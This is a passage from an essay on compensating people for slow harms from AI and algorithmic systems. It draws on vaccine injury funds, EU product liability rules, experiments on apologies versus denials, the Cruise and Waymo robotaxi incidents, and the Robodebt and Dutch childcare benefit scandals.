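| US vaccine injury program, to August 2026 | 26,670 | 49.9% |
| US countermeasures program, to June 2026 | 8,004 | 1.9% |
| UK vaccine damage payments for COVID-19, to September 2024 | 7,936 | 2.4% |

The schemes deal with different vaccines and injuries, so the gap doesn't prove that the stricter ones are unfair. But when Gyurko and Macleod surveyed 218 people who had claimed under the British scheme, many connected its unfairness with distrust of the government and compared themselves with the victims of well-known British scandals. The researchers recruited people through social media and a support group, so the most dissatisfied claimants may have been more likely to take part. Most of the public doesn't know about the scheme, which limits its effect on public confidence.

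Secrecy can cause distrust too. In *Vaccine injury compensation*, a study of Israel, a health ministry doctor argued that publishing settlements would reduce suspicion that officials were hiding injuries. Others feared that publicity would discourage people from getting vaccinated. AI companies also have to choose whether to make settlements public. In January 2026, Character.AI and Google agreed to settle lawsuits brought by several families, including Setzer's, but did not publish the terms. The families may have received fair compensation, but the public learned little about what had gone wrong.

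### Could a fund cover AI harms?

A fund would suit severe AI injuries that experts can recognize from agreed signs. For example, officials could presume that a chatbot contributed to a suicide attempt if it had given the person instructions or discouraged them from seeking help. Such cases are rare, so a small charge on each subscription could pay for them.

The fund would work badly for the imaginary chatbot that makes a million people lonelier. If it paid $10,000 to each of the 11 million lonely users, it would spend $110 billion to compensate for $10 billion of damage, and the levy would be $1,100 per user. Scaling each payment to the 9% chance that the chatbot was responsible, or about $909, would keep the total at $10 billion, but the million people the chatbot had harmed would get less than a tenth of their loss.

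Vaccine manufacturers also got protection from many lawsuits in return for the levy. The case for that protection was strong because the lawsuits threatened the supply of vaccines every child needed. Nothing suggests that lawsuits threaten the supply of chatbots in the same way. A flat levy also gives careless companies no extra reason to improve, though a fund could charge companies more if their products led to more claims.

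When nobody can identify the victims, paying for services may be better than paying individuals. The American tobacco settlement of 1998 took this approach, paying states that had treated sick smokers. But the states could spend the money as they liked, and only a small part went to preventing smoking.

Job losses have a closer precedent in a United States program that, from 1962, offered extra support, such as retraining, to workers who lost their jobs because of imports. Imports had to have contributed importantly to the job losses, but did not have to be the only cause. In *Costly Jobs* (2011), the political scientist Yotam Margalit found that job losses from foreign competition reduced President Bush's vote in 2004, but reduced it less where the government had approved more workers for this help. This is some of the best evidence that compensation can soften a political reaction to a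 slow harm, though it is only a correlation and concerns lost votes rather than demands for a ban. The program stopped accepting new groups of workers in 2022, when Congress let it lapse.

### Europe's new liability rules

The European Union has made it easier to sue over software instead of creating a compensation fund. Its member states must bring a new Product Liability Directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and the new rules will cover only products that go on sale after that date. The directive treats software, including AI, as a product, so people injured by a defect won't have to prove that the company was careless. They can claim for medically recognized psychological harm as well as physical injury.

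Courts can order companies to disclose evidence. If technical complexity makes it excessively difficult for a claimant to prove that a product was defective or that the defect caused the harm, the court must presume whichever of these the claimant has shown to be likely. The company can then try to prove otherwise. Injured people normally lose their right to claim ten years after the product goes on sale, but they have up to 25 years if the injury was slow to appear.

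These rules should help with some slow harms. For example, somebody who developed severe depression after years of using a chatbot could get its records from the company. But if the chatbot raised the risk of depression by a tenth, the claimant would still struggle to prove their case, because they have to show that the link is likely. Ordinary loneliness probably wouldn't count as a medical injury, and the directive doesn't cover a lost job or a missed interview.

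A second proposal would have filled a few of the gaps. In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive for cases where a company was at fault, including some discrimination cases. It would have let courts presume that the fault caused the AI system's harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and did so that October. People with such claims must now rely on each country's own law.

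### Apologies and denials

Explaining what happened costs a company much less than compensating for the harm, unless the explanation helps people sue. Psychologists have mostly studied the narrower question of whether to apologize or deny the accusation.

Kim, Ferrin and colleagues (2004), in *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion*, showed 200 students a video of an accountant interviewing for a job. The recruiter told her that people at her previous firm had accused her of understating a client's income on a tax return. Some students heard that she hadn't known the tax rules, and others heard that she had done it deliberately. She then either apologized and promised that it would not happen again, or denied responsibility and blamed office politics.

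An apology generally worked better than a denial when the job candidate was accused of incompetence, but a denial worked better when she was accused of dishonesty. The difference was largest in how honest the students thought she was (standardized coefficient 0.44), smaller in whether they would hire her (0.20), and not statistically significant in their willingness to take a risk on her.

Kim and colleagues think this is because people interpret the two kinds of failure differently. Even good accountants make mistakes, so admitting one proves little about an accountant's competence, and a promise to improve is believable. But people assume that honest accountants never falsify a return, so admitting to it once is enough to ruin an accountant's reputation.

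In a second experiment, the students later saw evidence showing whether the accountant was guilty. If she was, an earlier apology repaired trust better than an earlier denial, which they now knew was a lie. Silence doesn't seem to be a good alternative. Ferrin, Kim and colleagues (2007), in *Silence Speaks Volumes*, found that refusing to confirm or deny an accusation of dishonesty worked no better than apologizing. Fuoli et al. found that a company's denial could repair trust better than an apology even when there was strong evidence of guilt, so strong evidence may not be enough to make a denial backfire.

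Self-interest may not be enough to make companies honest. Suppose that denying a cover-up preserves one point of trust if no proof ever appears, but loses three points if it does. Denial then benefits the company on average as long as the chance of proof is below 25%. Slow harm lowers that chance and delays the consequences, as it did for tobacco companies. Rules that make companies disclose evidence would raise the chance of proof, so honesty would become the better choice sooner.

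Experiments suggest that a machine's apologies become less effective as it repeats its mistakes. In *Three Strikes and you are out!* (2023), Connor Esterwood and Lionel Robert had people work with a robot that repeatedly made mistakes and then, depending on the group, apologized, denied the mistake, explained it or promised to do better. By the third mistake, none of these responses fully restored trust. Taenyun Kim and Hayeon Song reported in 2021 that people forgave a humanlike investment adviser more readily when it took the blame for its bad advice, but forgave a machinelike one more readily when it blamed something else.

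These experiments measured trust soon after one or a few failures by a single person or machine. The public judges an AI company over years, and can also see whether the company fixes the product and compensates people. If the company only apologizes, people may see the apology as a way to avoid doing either.

### Cruise and Waymo

Real cases differ in how quickly somebody stopped the harm, how open those responsible were, and what the victims received.

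| Case | Machine learning? | Time to stop | Openness | Redress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise crash | Yes | 22 days, by state order | Withheld a key fact | Private settlement |
| Waymo on freeways | Yes | Paused after state order | Public recalls | No reported injuries |
| Flattering ChatGPT | Yes | Days | Published explanations | None |
| Character.AI and minors | Yes | About 21 months after a death | Settlement terms secret | Private settlements |
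| Dutch childcare benefits | Partly | Years | Officials long resisted criticism | At least €30,000 per recognized parent |
| Australia's Robodebt | No | About four years | Government defended it despite legal doubts | Refunds, then compensation |

On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi braked but hit her, then dragged her about 20 feet while pulling over. Cruise told reporters and regulators about the collision but did not make clear that the taxi had dragged her. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. Cruise recalled 950 cars in November, and its chief executive resigned. The company later admitted giving federal investigators a false report and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine. In December 2024 General Motors, which owned Cruise, stopped funding the robotaxis.

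A human driver caused the first impact, so Cruise might have survived the crash if it had been frank about how its car then dragged the pedestrian. But the dragging was also a serious safety failure, and California cited both safety and misrepresentation when it suspended Cruise.

In *Navigating autonomous vehicle crashes*, Testa, Ciacci and colleagues studied 29 posts that Cruise published on X between the crash and June 2024, and the 433 comments below them. Cruise began by blaming the other driver, posted nothing for about five months after October, and never apologized in these posts. Even so, the researchers' software rated 59% of the comments positive and 21% negative. Comments were mostly positive in October, turned negative after Cruise resumed posting in the spring, and improved again once it wrote about its safety work and new leaders.

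The study can't show that Cruise's posts caused these changes. People who comment on a robotaxi company's posts are often enthusiasts, and the software counted emotional words, so it could easily misread sarcasm. Regulators had lost confidence in Cruise while many commenters still supported it, so the reactions of a company's own followers can be a poor way to judge its response.

California regulators let Waymo expand to Los Angeles in March 2024, while Cruise was still suspended. One company's failure may therefore damage trust in other companies less among officials who know them than among the public.

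Waymo has since had its own problems. Fortune reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (November 2026) that several of its cars had entered a closed construction zone on a freeway, and one tried to get around highway patrol cars. California barred them from freeways on 11 November, and Waymo then paused freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year. It said nobody had been hurt. By the end of the month it had also issued two safety recalls, one of which had no fix yet, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (November 2026).

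Waymo kept driving on city streets, so the restriction on it was much narrower than the one on Cruise. Waymo's openness may have helped, but its cars had not seriously injured anyone in these incidents, as a Cruise car had. The comparison is better evidence that regulators can fit a restriction to a problem than that candor protects a company.

### Two benefit scandals

Governments can be responsible for slow harms too. Under a scheme known as Robodebt, the Australian government demanded about A$1.7 billion from more than 400,000 people who had received welfare benefits between 2015 and 2019. The system spread a person's yearly income evenly over 26 fortnights. This was simple arithmetic, not machine learning, although many people call Robodebt an AI scandal.

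Suppose somebody earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost the job and received benefits for the other half. The system would average the earnings to A$1,000 for every fortnight, including the 13 with no earnings, and calculate that the person had claimed too much. The person then had to prove otherwise, sometimes with payslips from years earlier.

Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging income this way might be unlawful. The government stopped relying on it in November 2019 and later agreed to refund people and cancel debts. A first settlement added A$112 million in compensation, less than A$300 per person. A royal commission concluded in 2023 that the scheme had been "neither fair nor legal", and the government agreed in 2025 to pay another A$475 million.

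In the Netherlands, the tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud and often demanded that they repay everything they had received. From 2013 it used a machine learning model to choose applications for officials to check, and one of the factors was whether a parent was Dutch. But the harsh treatment had begun before the model, and strict rules and suspicious officials caused much of the damage. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

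The Dutch government decided to pay every recognized victim at least €30,000. About 60% received exactly that after a full assessment, and the average was €40,400, according to the government's answers to the Dutch Senate (Eerste Kamer, 2026). It had paid more than €1.7 billion in this way by the end of 2025. The whole repair operation is now on course to cost €12 billion, according to NPO Radio 1's *Staatssecretaris toeslagenaffaire Palmen wil zichzelf overbodig maken*.

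It is hard to tell whether these remedies restored trust. In the Scanlon Foundation's surveys, trust in the Australian government rose from about a third of people in 2019 to more than half in 2020, as the government was giving up Robodebt, but the pandemic is a much more likely reason than the refunds. Dutch trust in parliament also rose in 2020, but by 2022 it had fallen to its lowest level in a decade. The benefits scandal probably contributed, but arguments over lockdowns and rising energy prices may have too. To isolate the effect of compensation, researchers would have to track victims' trust before and after they were paid.

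The Dutch fixed payment worked somewhat like the vaccine program's presumptions, because parents did not have to prove each loss to get the first €30,000. But some people may receive more than they lost. Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026) responds to newspaper reports of such overpayment.

Parents who say they lost more face the worst delays, because their losses have to be examined one by one. Hart van Nederland's *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in* (2026) reported in September that the foundation handling many of these claims completed about 300 a month but needed to complete at least 675 a month to finish by the end of 2027. At 300 a month, the work would take until about mid-2029. On 2 December the country's highest administrative court said it could not set a realistic deadline for decisions on actual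 losses, according to Raad van State's *Geen realistische beslistermijn vast te stellen bij besluiten Dienst Toeslagen* (2026).

The number of claims could still grow. Van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti (2026), in *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag*, ask the government about a 25 November ruling that the state is liable for harm to one affected parent's children. Dutch courts are still deciding who the scandal's victims are, nearly six years after it brought down a government.
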